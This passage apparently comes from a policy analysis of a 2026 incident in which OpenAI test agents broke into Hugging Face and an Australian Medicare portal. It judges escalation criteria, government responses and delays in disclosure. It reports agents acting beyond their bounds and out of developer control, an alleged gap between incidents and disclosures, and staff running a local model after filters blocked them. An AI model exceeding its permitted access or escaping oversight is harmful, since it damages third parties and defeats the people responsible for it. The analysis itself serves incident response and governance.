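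The eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues drafted for AI incidents give a similar result, though it depends on a difficult judgement about whether OpenAI lost control of its agents. The criteria call for immediate escalation when a developer loses control of a system. OpenAI's agents attacked another company for about two and a half days without OpenAI knowing, which is a loss of control in any ordinary sense. A narrower reading is that OpenAI kept control because it could still stop the agents, and it began shutting the tests down within hours of its alert on 19 July. The incident would then probably count as a near miss that exposed weaknesses elsewhere, and the result would be an alert. The broader reading is better, because the ability to stop a system is of little use while nobody knows that it needs stopping.

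Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July would have justified at least an alert. The company already knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, though not which model. Waiting for the developer's name would have delayed the alert by four days.

Whether to declare a full emergency is harder to judge. Under the procedure proposed earlier, the agency would have warned its members within hours of the report on 20 July, and its head would have had until 22 July to decide on an emergency. OpenAI was still shutting systems down on that date. It finished shutting down the main family of models on 23 July, then found and shut down another version on 29 July. A sensible head would have kept the incident at a low level of alert, explained why, and promised to reconsider if OpenAI could not soon confirm that everything was off. A more cautious head could have justified declaring an emergency,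 because nobody yet knew how far the agents had reached.

### What governments would have had to do

The agency would have had no reason to ask governments to restrict OpenAI's products, since the main system involved was an internal prototype. Its most useful request would have been for every frontier developer to search its test records for similar behaviour by a fixed date and to tell the owner of any system its agents had entered. According to The Next Web, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, so there were other cases to find.

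The US government would also have had to confirm that OpenAI had stopped the systems and preserved the evidence. Other governments could have passed the security fixes on to organisations that used the same software.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked their requests because the material looked like an attack. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on their own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. An agency could also ask developers to arrange such access beforehand, so that a verified victim would not have to negotiate for it during an attack.

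### What Australia heard, and from whom

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but reports differ on when it entered. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the entry to 18 July. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cite Albanese for 18 June, which fits the delay of nearly three months that they describe.

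OpenAI staff found the activity in mid-August while reviewing older records after the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September, the company told Australia in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Bot Mutiny, drawing on the *Guardian*, reports that Services Australia staff read the email on 11 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. It says they first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable.

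The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had been following OpenAI's troubles closely, and on 24 July it published advice about the Hugging Face attack. At that point, nobody in Australia knew that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That wish is understandable, but it is a bad reason to keep a victim waiting when a first notice can be two sentences long. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that the company apologised on 29 September and agreed to have its chief strategy officer appear before a parliamentary committee.

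The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, so under the eight criteria the breach might have led to only an alert, or to nothing. But Australia had a right to know about it. A duty to tell any government whose systems an AI agent has entered should apply even when the damage looks minor, because that government is often better placed than the developer to judge what the agent could have reached.

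### What governments did instead

The Security Council met on AI safety on 23 September, nine weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. ABC News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the company heads who appealed to the UN that day to regulate AI. The meeting may matter later, but it came too late to help contain the July incident.

American states used their existing powers to seek information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand by 15 states. It said OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI describes it as an internal prototype never meant for release. A short factual notice from an agency might have prevented that confusion.

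California went furthest, with its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaing OpenAI on 30 September and suing it on 16 November. The lawsuit calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). It also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, while publicly disclosing 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

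These are one side's allegations, and the two totals may use different definitions of an incident. But a gap that large is a good reason to give every incident a number and report it to someone outside the company.

The lawsuit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, so 80 violations would cost only $400,000. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, or to surrender profits, would matter much more. But a lawsuit is a slow way to find out what happened. Four months after the attack, the state was still complaining that it lacked a full list of incidents.

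The US-China incident channel did not yet exist in July, and neither government has publicly reported using it since. Even if the channel had existed, an American official could reasonably have decided that a break-in at Hugging Face was not the kind of national security threat Washington had in mind.

### Which delays an agency could have shortened

| Delay | Length | Could an agency have shortened it? |
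|---|---|---|
| From the first signs in late May to the security incident of 5 July | About six weeks | Hardly. Only OpenAI could see the evidence. |
| From that incident to the discovery on 20 July | 15 days | Possibly, if a compulsory report had led a regulator to ask why tests were resuming |
| From Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's discovery of its own part | 4 days | Yes, by perhaps two days |
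| From that discovery to notice to Hugging Face | Same day | No need |
| From that discovery to notice to governments | Unknown | Yes, to a day or two at most |
| From the agent's entry into the Australian portal to OpenAI's discovery of it | About eight weeks | Partly, if a July alert had set a deadline for searching old records |
| From that discovery to the email to Australia | About four weeks | Yes, to about two days |
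| From the email to Australia's first request for details | 12 days | Yes, with a contact point that someone had tested |
| From 20 July to an independent report | 37 days | By about a week, with a 30-day limit for preliminary findings |

An agency would have helped Australia most. OpenAI had already decided to tell the Australian government, and much of the delay came from waiting for a complete account and then using the wrong address. A deadline and a staffed contact point can fix both problems.

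The delays inside OpenAI are harder for an outsider to shorten. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. Better monitoring also would not have changed the decision on 27 June to let the test continue after an alert had worked. Under OpenAI's new rule on pausing, which addresses that mistake more directly, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agency could ask national regulators to require such a rule of every frontier developer, and to test it with alerts that the staff on duty do not know are drills.
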